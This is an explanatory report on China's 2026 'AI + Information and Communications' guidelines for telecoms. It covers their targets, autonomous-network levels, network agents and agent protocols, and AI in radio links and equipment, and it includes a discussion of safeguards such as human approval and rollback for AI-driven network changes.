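# China's 2026 guidelines for integrating AI with the telecom sector

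## What the ministry issued and what it asks for

In June 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and steers industrial policy, published a three-year programme to bring AI into the country's communications networks and strengthen those networks so they can carry AI to everyone else. The programme, document no. 121 of 2026, is formally titled "Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development of 'AI + Information and Communications' (2026–2028)" (the guidelines). The guidelines contain 17 tasks in four areas, a few targets for 2028 and a less specific description of where the sector should stand in 2030.

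The ministry signed the document on 3 June and released it on 10 June. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the release in English the same day in *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026). *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan*, a briefing by the advisory firm China Policy, wrongly dates the release to 12 June.

### A notice to officials and state firms

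"Implementation opinions" are an administrative directive that a Chinese ministry uses to tell lower authorities and the state firms in its sector what to work towards and roughly how. They are not a law and carry no penalties of their own, so a company that ignored them would not in itself be breaking the law. In the cover notice, 工业和信息化部 (2026), which is MIIT's Chinese name, tells provincial industry departments, provincial communications administrations and "relevant units" to carry out the document conscientiously in the light of actual conditions. There is still pressure to comply, because officials answer to the bodies above them and the state owns the big network companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions on innovative development* (2026), an entry in a policy database, lists the document as in force from 3 June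 and classes it as a "design requirement". That label suggests product regulation, which the notice hardly supports.

Of the two kinds of provincial office on the address list, the industry departments belong to the provincial governments and handle manufacturing and industrial policy, while the communications administrations are MIIT's regional telecom regulators. Shanghai's communications administration is typical. Its *Action Plan for Accelerating the Development of a World-Class Business Environment* (2026) is a 15-point programme on matters such as fair competition and efficient service in the city's telecom market.

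Directives of this kind usually pass down through several levels of government, and each level writes its own version. 包头市人民政府 (2026), the city government of Baotou in Inner Mongolia, issued a three-year AI plan in May 2026 that cites a State Council document and the regional government's plan for carrying it out, and adapted it to the city's heavy industry. 福建省工业和信息化厅 (2026), the industry department of Fujian province, told its cities to write two other MIIT plans, on the industrial internet, into local priorities and to check progress regularly. The guidelines' practical effect will therefore depend a good deal on what provinces write after them.

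The basic telecom operators, the state-owned companies licensed to run China's public networks, are to do most of the building. Bell (2026), in *China*, counts four of them in 5G: China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Broadnet, which launched in 2022. Together they had 1.2 billion active 5G subscriptions at the end of 2025, almost three times as many as India, the next largest market. The June notice does not address them by name, whereas 工业和信息化部 (2025) addressed a plan for linking up computing centres directly to China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. This time they presumably come under "relevant units". MIIT's telecom development department still lists the operators first among the companies that are to do the work, ahead of equipment makers and internet firms, in its official explanation. China Electronics News published the explanation as *进一步推动人工智能与信息通信深度融合创新发展*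 (中国电子报, 2026).

### The policies above the guidelines

In its explanation, the ministry cites two higher policies as the reason for the document. One is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. An article in 中国电子报 (2025) gives targets for its three stages. More than 70% of potential users should have adopted new smart devices and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered what the planners call an intelligent economy and an intelligent society.

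The other policy is the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030, which calls for full implementation of AI Plus in every trade. Neither policy contains a work plan for telecoms, and the guidelines provide one. China Policy says they turn a broad agenda into sector targets, funding channels and technical workstreams. This overstates the detail on funding, since the ministry's explanation has one sentence on money and gives no sum.

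### How a call or a data request crosses the network

Most of the 17 tasks concern one part of the network, which a phone call can help illustrate. Suppose someone in Shanghai calls a mobile phone in Chengdu, some 1,700 kilometres to the west. The caller's mobile turns their voice into small packets of data and sends them by radio to a base station, the antennas and electronics on a nearby mast or roof. The radio links between phones and base stations are usually the only parts of the journey without a cable.

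The access network carries the packets over optical fibre from the base station to the operator's nearest equipment room. Home broadband joins here too. The fibre from a flat meets those of its neighbours at a splitter, and one shared line runs on to the equipment room. The metropolitan network gathers traffic from across the city and brings it to the core, a set of computers that check who the subscriber is, keep track of which base station each phone is using and choose the onward route. The backbone, which is long-distance fibre between cities, carries the packets to Chengdu, where they pass through the same stages in reverse. If the two people use different operators, the packets also change networks at an interconnection point.

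A data request starts the same way but goes to a server in a data centre, which may be in the same city or another province. The response returns along a similar path. A question to a chatbot is a data request with one extra step, called inference, in which the data centre's chips run a trained AI model to produce the answer.

Every stage adds some latency, the delay before data arrives. Distance adds more, which no equipment can remove. Light takes about one millisecond to travel through 200 kilometres of fibre, so data takes at least eight milliseconds to get from Shanghai to Chengdu. Operators can cut the delay by removing intermediate stages or by edge computing, which puts computers close to the user, for example at a base station. The ministry intends to do both. *工信部：加强高端光电芯片和器件研发 大力发展人工智能手机和电脑等产品* (2026), a long extract from the guidelines on the state news site 中国网, includes instructions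 to simplify the layers between core and edge, and to work on the interconnection points and the routes between computing hubs in eastern, central and western China.

The ministry also asks for more uplink capacity, which carries data from devices to the network, on both home fibre and 5G-Advanced (5G-A), the upgraded form of 5G that operators are now deploying. Operators built their networks mainly for downloading, because people watch far more video than they send, but an AI agent that works from a live camera needs a lot of upload capacity.

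China already has a very large radio network. The ministry's explanation gives a figure of 5.009 million 5G base stations for June 2026, but monthly statistics in 中国电子报 show that this was the count at the end of April, 171,000 more than at the end of 2025. In September, Yu Xiaohui, a vice-minister at MIIT, said in a speech that the number was above 5.15 million, according to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*, a report for Xinhua. The latest figure, for the end of October, is 5.281 million. According to 赵 (2026), in *工信部：10月户均流量25.28GB创新高*, this is 40.6% of all mobile base stations in the country, up from 38.7% in April, and 1.326 billion mobile subscribers, or 71.6%, now use 5G. The station count is a fair measure of coverage and capacity, but it doesn't show how many stations have the 5G-A upgrade or on-site AI computing, which several of the tasks concern.

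### Three roles for telecoms, and 17 tasks

The ministry's explanation describes three roles for the telecom industry in relation to AI. The first is to use AI to plan, build, maintain and run its own networks. The ministry says AI has already produced results in predicting faults, saving energy and answering customers. The second is to supply the connections and computing power that AI models run on. The ministry cites long-distance links already in service that carry 400 gigabits (billion bits) per second, and 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). The third is to combine AI with telecom networks and sell the result to other industries. A factory, for example, might buy a 5G connection together with software that spots defects on camera or controls machines precisely from a distance.

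The first three areas of the guidelines follow these roles, and a fourth, governance, applies to all three. The table lists the tasks in the ministry's order.

| Area | Task | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| **Upgrading the industry** | 1. Network technology | Research AI-driven designs for 5G-A, 6G, optical networks and the industrial internet |
| | 2. Network agents | Develop AI models and agents for network work, and a Chinese protocol through which agents communicate |
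| | 3. Network equipment | Put AI computing and algorithms inside network devices |
| | 4. Building and running networks | Use AI from planning to customer service, and across separate parts of the network |
| | 5. Edge inference | Run models near users, for transport, low-altitude aviation, manufacturing and entertainment |
| | 6. AI cloud services | Offer platforms and models as services; host agents in the cloud |
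| **Foundations for AI** | 7. Transmission | Build 400 and 800 gigabit backbones and faster metropolitan links |
| | 8. Computing sites | Arrange data centres in three tiers (hub, region, edge) and link them through national and regional platforms |
| | 9. Joint supply of computing and network | Offer more types of leased line, connect customers faster, widen the uplink |
| **Applications** | 10. Devices | Develop AI phones, computers, home devices and wearables; connect robots |
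| | 11. Consumer services | Offer personal assistants, home management and home care |
| | 12. Other industries | Sell networks together with industry-specific models; make packages for small firms |
| | 13. Public welfare | Apply AI to health monitoring, care of the old and the young, and classrooms |
| **Governance** | 14. Supervision | Monitor the telecom market online and warn of risks |
| | 15. Security | Use AI against attacks, spam and fraud; test intelligent equipment and agents |
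| | 16. Standards | Build a Chinese system of standards and take part in international bodies |
| | 17. Public services for the industry | Run trials with the operators; grade networks and computing services |

The categories overlap in places. Edge inference and AI cloud services, for instance, are both under "upgrading the industry", although their customers are mostly outside it. The ministry has road traffic, drones and factories in mind. An operator could use AI chips at a base station to tune its own radio signals and, at other times, rent them to a factory, so one purchase may count towards several tasks.

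The ministry does not press all 17 tasks equally hard, and its verbs give some idea of the differences. It wants operators to "speed up" construction of the 400 and 800 gigabit backbone, a technology they already have in service. Faster metropolitan links are to advance "in an orderly way". For AI computing inside network equipment and at the edge, the verb is only "explore", a cautious word in Chinese policy writing, so tasks 3 and 5 are closer to an invitation to experiment than an order to build. The caution suits this field, where the ministry admits there are unsolved problems in the core technologies, in how to combine them and in the business models.

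Three special initiatives accompany the tasks, in boxes set into the text. 新华网's *3年内城域算力1毫秒时延圈覆盖率有望不低于75%* (2026), the Chinese-language report on Xinhua's website, names them:

- The network autonomy initiative is meant to raise the ability of networks to configure, repair and optimise themselves.
- The computing-network technology initiative concerns the hardware that connects AI chips and data centres. Its contents, in China Policy's summary, include fast optical and switching chips and trials of networks that mix optical with electrical switching.
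- The computing services initiative is about selling the result. It includes platforms that bring together computing power, data, models and applications, and facilities that take a customer from training a model through testing to commercial use.

### Targets for 2028, aims for 2030

Three targets for 2028 are specific enough to be worth following:

- Networks should reach an initial stage of high-level autonomy, meaning that they largely run themselves.
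- The industry should have produced more than 30 high-value use cases.
- One-millisecond computing zones, the parts of a metropolitan area from which computing power is reachable within one millisecond, should have at least 75% coverage.

Alongside these targets, the ministry set softer goals, such as intelligent operations and services at an "internationally advanced level" and a batch of typical applications and specialised agents. Only the second and third targets have numbers. The use-case target is the weaker of the two because it depends on what officials agree to call high-value.

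The guidelines set only general goals for 2030, without numbers, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to meet them. The ministry hopes for significant breakthroughs in the core technologies that join AI to networks, and for much better services that combine communications, sensing, computing and AI. It also expects a complete industrial ecosystem by then.

Short accounts of the document tend to blur the difference between its work programme, which ends in 2028, and its outlook for the two years after that. Xinhua keeps them separate, with a "three-year plan" in the headline and the 2030 aims in their own paragraph. USITO's *MIIT released Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development*, a notice from a trade body for American technology firms, refers to China's "medium- to long-term policy direction", which is easily paraphrased as "a plan to 2030". A reader who takes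 that paraphrase literally may suppose that the 75% target is due in 2030, or that the 2030 aims are as firm as the target.

Numbers for 2030 appear in a separate, later document, the five-year plan for the telecom and internet sector (*信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, 2026). Published in September 2026, the plan has 13 indicators, most of them with a value for 2030. It calls for China to increase the number of 5G base stations per 10,000 people from 34 in 2025 to 50 in 2030, and for operators to build 500,000 new 5G-A stations. For a population of about 1.4 billion, 50 per 10,000 would mean about 7 million stations, or roughly 430,000 more each year from 2026 to 2030. Operators added about 443,000 in the first ten months of 2026.

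## Using AI to run telecom networks

Telecom operators already automate much of their work, such as collecting alarms and restarting frozen equipment. By 2028 the ministry wants something closer to an autonomous network, in which engineers only set goals and handle exceptions. Task 2, on network agents, and task 4, on building and running networks, contribute to this goal, and the network autonomy initiative supports them.

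According to the ministry's explanation, models should combine perception, analysis, decision and execution in one process that spans separate parts of the network. So far, AI has mostly helped with individual tasks. An operator might use one tool to forecast traffic and another to sort complaints, with people passing information between them.

### From alarm to repair

Perception, analysis, decision and execution make up a control loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. A telecom network works on the same principle, but with far more measurements and many possible causes for each problem.

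In 2026 MIIT approved China's first industry standards for autonomous networks, including one for handling faults. *中国移动牵头推动我国首批自智网络行业标准正式发布* (中华网, 2026), which reads like a China Mobile press release, lists that standard's five steps: identify the abnormal event, locate it, draw up a plan, carry out the plan and feed back the result.

1. **Identify.** The optical receivers at both ends of the cable lose their light and raise alarms. Routers report dead links. The management system can no longer reach the 40 stations, and if it raises six alarms for each, engineers have 240 on their screens within a minute or so. None of them mentions a cable.
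2. **Locate.** Software groups the alarms that began at about the same time and compares them with a map of the network. All 40 stations depend on the same cable, and the optical alarms came first, so one break would explain everything. A test device then sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the reflection. If the reflection returns after 0.23 milliseconds, the pulse has travelled 46 kilometres there and back (at 200 kilometres per millisecond), and the break is 23 kilometres away.
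3. **Plan.** The traffic could take another cable. If the broken one carried 60 gigabits per second and the other has room for only 50, the system has to choose what to slow down. It would presumably protect emergency calls and put up with blurry video.
4. **Carry out.** The system sends new routes to the routers and opens a repair order that gives the location of the break.
5. **Feed back.** The system checks whether the stations are back and whether the second cable has become congested. If the change has made matters worse, it restores the old routes and tries another plan.

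The loop shortens customer outages and spares engineers from reading 240 alarms to find one cause. Someone still has to drive out and splice the fibre, however autonomous the network is.

The same standard sorts abnormal events into risks, degradations and interruptions. The excavator caused an interruption. A cable signal that has been weakening for weeks is a risk, and it becomes a degradation once it starts to corrupt data. Fault prediction means starting the loop while the problem is still a risk, before customers notice anything.

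A companion standard describes an architecture with four layers of management, for individual devices, resources, services and the operator's business, and separate loops for resources, services and business. The resource loop would reroute traffic around a broken cable. If a hospital had paid for a guaranteed connection on that cable, a service loop would have to check that the new route still met the guarantee. The architecture standard took effect on 1 June 2026, two days before the ministry signed the guidelines, and the standard on faults followed on 1 September.

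### What "high-level autonomy" means

TM Forum, an international association of telecom operators and their suppliers, grades autonomous networks from level 0 to level 5. The scale resembles the one for self-driving cars. The equipment maker Huawei (华为) makes the same comparison in its *迈向智能世界白皮书2023* (2023), where its name for the technology translates as "autonomous driving network".

| Level | Name | Division of work |
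|---|---|---|
| **0** | Manual | People run the network, with monitoring tools to help them |
| **1** | Assisted | The system performs repetitive subtasks that people have set up in advance |
| **2** | Partial autonomy | The system runs a closed loop for some units under certain conditions |
| **3** | Conditional autonomy | The system monitors and executes; people share the analysis and the decisions |
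| **4** | High autonomy | The system also analyses and decides, across several parts of the network; people still share in setting goals |
| **5** | Full autonomy | The system runs every service and every part of the network throughout its life |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 shifts decisions from engineers to the system. At level 3, the system in the fibre example would identify the broken cable and suggest two other routes, and an engineer would pick one. At level 4, the system picks the route itself and the engineer reads about it afterwards. Level 4 also calls for more prediction and for decisions that span several parts of the network, such as adjusting radio settings and cable routes together. Engineers spend more of their time stating the result they want, which the industry calls intent. For example, an engineer might specify that a hospital's connection must never drop below a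 certain speed and leave the method to the system.

A wrong diagnosis at level 3 leads to a bad suggestion that an engineer may reject, but at level 4 it can lead the system to change a working network within seconds.

Levels 1 to 4 apply to selected scenarios, and only level 5 covers all of them. An operator can therefore be at level 4 for cable faults and level 2 for planning new base stations. A claim that a whole network "is at level 4" doesn't mean much without a list of the scenarios or an explanation of how the operator averaged their levels.

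The ministry's 2028 target is for networks to reach an "initial stage" of 高等级自智, which Xinhua translates as "high-level autonomous intelligence". Neither the target nor the ministry's explanation gives a level number. The phrase most likely means Level 4, since TM Forum calls that level "high" autonomy and Chinese companies use very similar wording. For example, the subtitle of *共筑生态，智联未来* (2026), a white paper by the equipment maker ZTE on its work in this field, pairs "L4" with a near-identical phrase. However, Task 17 includes research into a system for grading how intelligent networks are, which could be stricter or looser than TM Forum's.

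The guidelines also list high-level autonomy among the core technologies that need concerted research, according to *信息通信业迎利好！* (张, 2026), a National Business Daily report. The ministry has thus set a three-year deadline for something it still regards as partly a research problem.

Later national plans are no more precise. The *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, the sector's five-year plan, has no autonomy level among its 13 indicators. In November 2026, MIIT and two other national bodies issued the *新一代通信网建设实施方案*, a plan for new-generation networks. Its overall aim for 2030 is to make networks much more intelligent.

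Shanghai has been more specific. In February 2026, four months before the guidelines came out, the city's communications administration announced a plan to reach level 4 "as defined by international standard organizations" by the end of 2028, according to GMT8 Press (2026), in *Shanghai*. The plan comes with numbers:

- AI functions should reach 60% of the wireless network.
- The city should have 35,000 5G-A base stations that combine three blocks of radio spectrum for higher speeds.
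- AI functions should reach 40% of several kinds of wired equipment, including home broadband gateways, routers and optical transport sites. The same figure applies to new or renovated sites for the equipment that connects homes by fibre.

All of these targets except the level itself measure installation, so the two kinds need separate checks. A router with an AI function counts towards the 40% even if an engineer still approves every change it proposes, so Shanghai could meet each percentage and remain at level 3. A central system might also reach level 4 for cable faults while most routers had no AI of their own.

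### Large models, small models and training data

The ministry asks for research on getting large and small models to work together, because neither is suited to the whole loop. A large language model can read an engineer's notes, an equipment manual and a customer's complaint, and suggest how they are related, but it is slow and expensive to run. It may take several seconds to answer, while a 5G base station divides its radio capacity among phones a thousand or more times a second. Small models can keep up, and they can run on modest hardware in or near the equipment, but each typically does only one job, such as forecasting the next hour's traffic or spotting an unusual pattern in a signal.

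It makes sense to have small models monitor the measurements continuously and to use a large model when something needs explaining. In the fibre example, one small model would detect the loss of light and another would estimate how much traffic the other cable could take. The large model would combine these results with the network map and the maintenance records, which might show that someone had permission to dig there that morning, and draft the plan. The large model would use the small ones as tools, and because their numbers come from measurements, it would have less to infer.

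Both kinds need training data that is hard to find outside the telecom companies. A general-purpose language model has been trained on technical standards and manuals from the public internet, but probably on very few real alarm logs paired with the cause an engineer eventually found. Operators keep these logs private because they contain details of critical infrastructure and sometimes of customers. Each manufacturer's equipment also records events differently. Serious faults are rare, so even a large operator may have only a handful of examples of the failures that matter most.

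In response, the five-year plan calls for high-quality datasets, large models and agents to run networks safely. It also asks for general rules on how the industry collects, stores and processes data. Another 2026 standard, on managing knowledge, may help determine what the datasets should contain. It divides the knowledge an autonomous network needs into facts, principles, skills and "interpersonal knowledge". For the broken cable, the facts would include which stations it serves, the principles would explain why a weakening signal often precedes a failure, and the skills would include rerouting traffic. Interpersonal knowledge presumably means knowing whom to contact, such as the crew responsible for that stretch of road.

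Assembling the data is partly a legal and commercial problem. Pan Helin, an economist on one of MIIT's expert committees, said in the interview with Zhang that moving data between domains creates privacy risks, and that computing on encrypted data to avoid those risks uses more energy.

### Getting agents to work together

*AI智能体与6G通信*, a set of slides on agents and 6G by 徐 (2024), who works for a China Mobile subsidiary, divides an agent into a controller that contains a large model, a part that takes in information and a part that acts or uses tools. An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in the last part, which lets it issue a command to reroute traffic instead of only telling an engineer which command to use.

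Operators organise their networks in domains, such as radio, optical transport and the core, each with its own engineers and management software. In *Large Model based Agents for Network Operation and Maintenance*, a proposal from China Mobile, Guo (2025) blames isolated systems and fragmented data for a lot of repetitive manual work. If a fibre cable breaks, for example, the optical team sees a loss of light, the radio team sees 40 stations go offline and the call centre gets complaints from customers. The teams may take some time to realise that these problems have the same cause.

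Multi-agent work would give each domain an agent and have the agents share a diagnosis. It is riskier than automation within one domain, because the agents' actions can conflict even when each is reasonable given the information that agent has. A radio agent without information about the cable fault might restart all 40 stations, or raise the transmit power of neighbouring stations to cover the gap. If the transport agent restores the connection a minute later, the 40 stations come back on while their neighbours are still covering the same area, and the signals interfere. To prevent this, the agents need the same information about the fault, a rule about which of them is in charge, and a way to reserve equipment while they are changing it.

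That is the job of an agent communication protocol. For network operations it would have to specify at least the following:

- **Identity.** An agent must be able to find others and verify that they are what they claim to be.
- **Permissions.** The radio agent may be allowed to ask for a new route, for example, without being allowed to change the routers itself.
- **Vocabulary.** Agents from different manufacturers need the same names and units for devices, faults and measurements.
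- **Progress.** Each agent has to know whether another has accepted a task, finished it or failed, and what to do if it gets no reply.
- **Records.** Investigators will want to know afterwards which agent asked for which change, and on what evidence.

徐 groups the requirements under trust and networking. The five-year plan deals mainly with identity. It proposes a registry for agents on the internet, with checks on who they are and who owns them, and an upgrade of the domain name system so that agents can look each other up, much as a browser looks up a website. The November plan adds that new internet exchanges, the physical sites where networks already swap traffic, should also connect agents.

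Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, in 2024, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. The ministry nonetheless wants an agent protocol that is 自主, a word that in Chinese industrial policy usually means developed and controlled at home. Its explanation gives no reason, but security is probably one. Whoever maintains a protocol decides how it changes, and network agents will be able to reconfigure national infrastructure. The five-year plan calls for a "secure and controllable" communications industry. Another likely reason is commercial, since companies that shape a standard early usually have products ready for it first.

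A purely Chinese protocol could split the market. Chinese manufacturers sell equipment abroad, and Nokia helped draft the Chinese standard on knowledge management. Pan already lists fragmented technical standards as one of the industry's problems. The planners seem aware of this risk, because the five-year plan also calls for China's agent network to work with the main international systems. 徐 goes further and argues that five standards bodies, four of them international, should develop a single framework together.

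Chinese organisations are also working through international bodies. In *Signalling and protocol for AI-agent communication network in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (February 2026), China Mobile proposed changes to a text on agent signalling in 5G and later networks at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Others have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei and the government research institute CAICT, proposes a concept and architecture for a network management agent. *Agent Communication Framework for Network AIOps* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with how such agents should communicate. These drafts are early proposals by individuals and have no official standing.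 A draft by Guo lapsed in April 2026 after six months without a new version.

### What operators have achieved

The ministry says operators have obtained results in fault prediction, energy saving and customer service, but it gives no figures. In a panel discussion that 王 (2026) reported in October in *从“万物互联”到“万智智联”，新一代通信网如何托起移动AI？*, Liu Guangyi, a chief expert at China Mobile, said the industry was adding AI computing to base stations and the core network. Liu also said it had trained models for nearly 200 scenarios to bring networks towards "autonomy 4.0", presumably level 4. That figure doesn't show how many models are in daily use or how often they are right.

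Fault prediction shows why the missing figures matter, because a tool that seems accurate can still produce mostly false warnings. If an operator has a million base stations and 1,000 develop a fault on a given day, a tool that predicts 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy stations would produce 900 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones. An engineer sent to check a warning would find nothing wrong about 11 times in 12. The operator might still find the tool useful if checking a station remotely costs almost nothing. Judging the tool requires knowing the share of faults it catches, the share of its warnings that are false and how far ahead the warnings come.

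AI energy-saving systems usually forecast demand and switch off part of a base station's radio equipment when few people are using it. Operators have a reason to use them because the five-year plan calls for carbon emissions per unit of telecom business to fall by 17% over five years. A convincing test would compare similar stations with and without the AI over the same weeks, because traffic and weather also affect electricity use. It would also subtract the electricity the AI uses from the savings and show that customers' connections had not become slower.

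If a chatbot handles a larger share of customer service calls, it may be solving more problems, or more customers may be giving up. A better test than the number of calls that staff no longer answer would be whether the same customer complains again within a week or two. The more interesting applications connect the complaint to the network. ZTE's white paper includes an agent for home broadband complaints. Such an agent could in principle test the customer's line while the customer is still describing the problem, and pass the results to the maintenance system.

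The white paper describes several other cases in level 4 operation, including an agent that monitors faults across the network from end to end and one that makes changes to transport networks. ZTE also aims to do maintenance without work orders, the tickets that teams now pass to one another. Eliminating them would be a visible sign that the system is making decisions on its own. Because ZTE sells this equipment and developed part of the work in a joint laboratory with China Mobile, its account is better evidence of what suppliers are attempting than of how well the technology works.

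An operator can be certified at level 4 autonomy for a single scenario. A certificate for handling faults in one city's optical network would therefore be a real achievement but weak evidence of autonomy in other provinces. Progress on standards is easier to confirm. According to 中华网, China Mobile has led work on more than 30 further standards for autonomous networks that await publication, and another 30 are under study. These should make it easier to compare operators if they all apply the same definitions.

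Language models and agents could face a stricter test before they are used on a live network. Testers could replay past faults, withhold the causes engineers found, and count how often the model identifies them. The faults should come from regions and equipment absent from the training data, and the score should penalise harmful actions more than unhelpful ones. Testers could build on F.748.46 (2025), a standard listed on ITU's *AI Agents* page, which sets out requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large models. It covers agents in general, so a good score would not prove that an agent can safely reroute a city's traffic.

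### Three obstacles

Liu named three bottlenecks, the first of which is inconsistent data. Manufacturers have no common rules for interfaces, formats or how often their equipment reports. If one maker's base stations send measurements every minute and another's every 15 minutes, the slower stations can look healthy for up to 15 minutes after a cable breaks, and a system that relies on their data will misjudge where the fault is. Differences in definition can be worse because they are harder to notice. If two manufacturers count dropped calls differently, a model may become biased toward one brand of equipment. Standards can fix much of this for new equipment, but operators will be running older stations for years.

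Liu's second concern is that AI functions can have conflicting goals. Engineers have designed most of them separately for specific scenarios, rather than building them into the network as one system. A function that saves electricity would switch equipment off, while one that protects connection quality would keep it on. Liu said that robot makers are asking for upload speeds of 200 megabits per second. At a quiet factory at night, the energy function might detect only a few connections and shut down capacity that the robots need. The two functions could also alternately switch the same equipment off and on.

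One remedy is to treat one goal as a limit on the other, so that the system uses as little electricity as possible while every robot keeps its 200 megabits. Another is to rank the goals, with emergency calls at the top. The Chinese standard on intent includes a stage for evaluating an instruction before the system issues it, and functions for coordinating and verifying instructions, which engineers can use to resolve conflicts. People still have to decide which customers and goals come first, and the ranking may be contentious when a paying factory competes with ordinary subscribers.

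The third obstacle is hallucination, when a language model produces something plausible but false. Liu asked how operators could control the damage. In an automatic loop, the system may act on an invented router name that would only be a nuisance in a report for an engineer. Small error rates also add up over the loop's five steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing catches the errors, roughly one run in ten will go wrong.

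Liu offered no remedy in 王's account. Engineers have several at their disposal, and all of them have limits.

Human approval of the system's proposed changes works best when they are few and important. An engineer who receives 200 proposals in an eight-hour shift has under two and a half minutes for each, and if nearly all of them are correct, the engineer will soon approve them out of habit. Requiring approval is also hard to reconcile with the 2028 target, because a system that waits for permission every time is at level 3. A reasonable compromise would let the system make small, reversible changes alone and require approval only for those that could affect many customers.

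**Simulation before execution** lets the system try a change on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. ZTE's white paper describes two uses, adjusting radio networks and estimating the effects of switching services from one pool of servers to another. A simulation can catch a route that would overload a cable, but not an error that the twin shares with the AI model, such as a map that still shows a cable engineers removed last week.

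**Rollback** restores the previous settings if the check at the end of the loop fails, but it only works if the equipment is still reachable. In October 2021 a faulty command during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, after a bug in an auditing tool kept it from blocking the command. The engineers' remote access relied on the same network, so some of them had to travel to the data centres, and the company's services were down for about six hours. No language model was involved, and the company had experienced staff. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping a separate network for emergency access and by trying each change on a few devices before extending it to the rest.

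Operators can also limit what the model can do by having it choose from a list of approved actions instead of writing commands freely, and by using ordinary software to check that every device it names exists. This removes the crudest hallucinations, but the model can still choose a permitted action for the wrong reason.

These methods are familiar from ordinary network engineering. It is much less clear how well they work when a language model makes the proposals at the scale of a Chinese operator, and neither the ministry nor Liu has given failure rates. The five-year plan calls for a system to assess the safety of AI in network operations and a national facility that can test extreme accidents. The only deadline for either is the end of the plan in 2030, two years after networks are due to reach high-level autonomy. Task 15 of the guidelines calls for testing the functions, performance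 and risks of network agents.

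## Building AI into radio links, network equipment and edge sites

Network agents work from an operator's management systems, where an answer can take several seconds. Tasks 1, 3 and 5 would put AI much closer to the traffic, in the radio link between phone and mast, inside routers and other equipment, and on edge computers that run models for customers. Some of these models would have to finish in less than a millisecond.

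### Compressing a phone's report on its signal

The business news outlet 第一财经 (2026) reports that Task 1 includes research on a more intelligent "air interface", the industry's term for the radio link. The most studied example involves a short report that phones send many times a second.

A 5G base station aims a signal at one phone by adjusting what each of its many antennas transmits. To do this, it needs a current estimate of how radio waves reach that phone after bouncing off walls and vehicles. Where uploads and downloads share a frequency, the base station can often estimate this from the phone's transmissions. Otherwise the phone has to take the measurements and report them back.

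Phones now do this with a codebook, a standard list of beam patterns that both ends of the link store. The phone reports the closest entry, along with the signal quality and the number of parallel data streams the channel can carry, as *On Channel Model to Bridge the Gap between MIMO Design and Performance* (2026) describes. Every 5G phone supports the basic codebook, Type I. Only about 20% of 5G devices support the more precise Type II, according to *Precoding Matrix Indicator in the 5G NR Protocol* (2026).

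The AI version replaces the codebook with two neural networks. An encoder on the phone squeezes the measurements into a short code, and a decoder at the base station rebuilds them. Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, tested this with a Qualcomm prototype phone and a Nokia prototype base station. A full description of the beam settings covered 8 antennas, 70 slices of spectrum and 4 data streams, with two 16-bit numbers for each combination. That comes to 71,680 bits every 10 milliseconds, or about 7.2 megabits per second of upload for the report alone. The encoder cut it to 2,560 bits, 28 times less. (Codebooks also compress the report, so the saving over current phones is smaller.)

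Aiming the signal more accurately speeds up downloads, and in the Nokia and Qualcomm tests the AI method outperformed one without AI. The size of the gain depends on the comparison, because a coarse codebook such as Type I is easier to beat than a precise one. 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile standards, chose a demanding baseline, an enhanced Type II codebook. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) reports that 3GPP studied AI compression for a second round to find a better balance between performance and complexity. 3GPP now aims to specify the method in Release 20, the current edition of its standards.

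### Why phone and base station need matching models

The base station can read a compressed report only if its decoder has learned the code used by the phone's encoder. Different companies usually make the phone and the base station, and neither wants to share its model.

If one company trained both halves, it would have to hand one over. Two companies could also train them together by exchanging intermediate results, but 3GPP gave that option low priority. According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), 3GPP has concentrated on separate training and is considering two ways to make the halves compatible. It could publish a reference model for every company to train against, or companies could share datasets.

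In work by Korpi and colleagues, Qualcomm trained its encoder with a stand-in decoder, ran a large set of measurements through the encoder, and gave Nokia the measurements and the resulting codes. Nokia then trained its own decoder to turn the codes back into measurements, without access to Qualcomm's model. The phone attaches a model number to each report so that the base station can decode it. The team also designed a single decoder that can serve several encoders, so a base station would not need to store one for every phone brand.

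Updates are harder because when a phone maker changes its encoder, every base station its customers use may need a new decoder, and China has more than five million 5G base stations. Training the base station's decoder first, instead of the phone's encoder, would let phone makers revise their encoders without requiring new decoders.

An AI function that runs only in the base station avoids the matching problem. *Sim2Field* (2025) used AI to estimate the channel from a phone's transmissions and recorded up to 40% more throughput than a conventional method. The test used one phone in an indoor lab, 15 metres from the antenna, and the model was trained on a 3D copy of that room. Models with more general training did less well. An operator might therefore have to train a model for each site or accept a smaller gain.

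3GPP has standardised the signalling for AI that selects beams, locates devices and predicts how a channel will change, but a radio link designed by AI from end to end is still a proposal for 6G. 环球网's *中国移动副总经理李慧镝:AN L4驱动众智启新时代* (2026) quotes a China Mobile executive as saying that the company had completed an "intelligent" upgrade of more than 400,000 base stations. The number alone doesn't show whether the upgrade changed the radio link or only added functions such as energy saving.

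### AI processors inside network equipment

In its explanation of task 3, the ministry says AI computing inside network devices is meant to identify which type of service traffic belongs to, schedule that traffic, optimise performance and improve security. The work would differ a good deal between devices.

| Equipment | What AI could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
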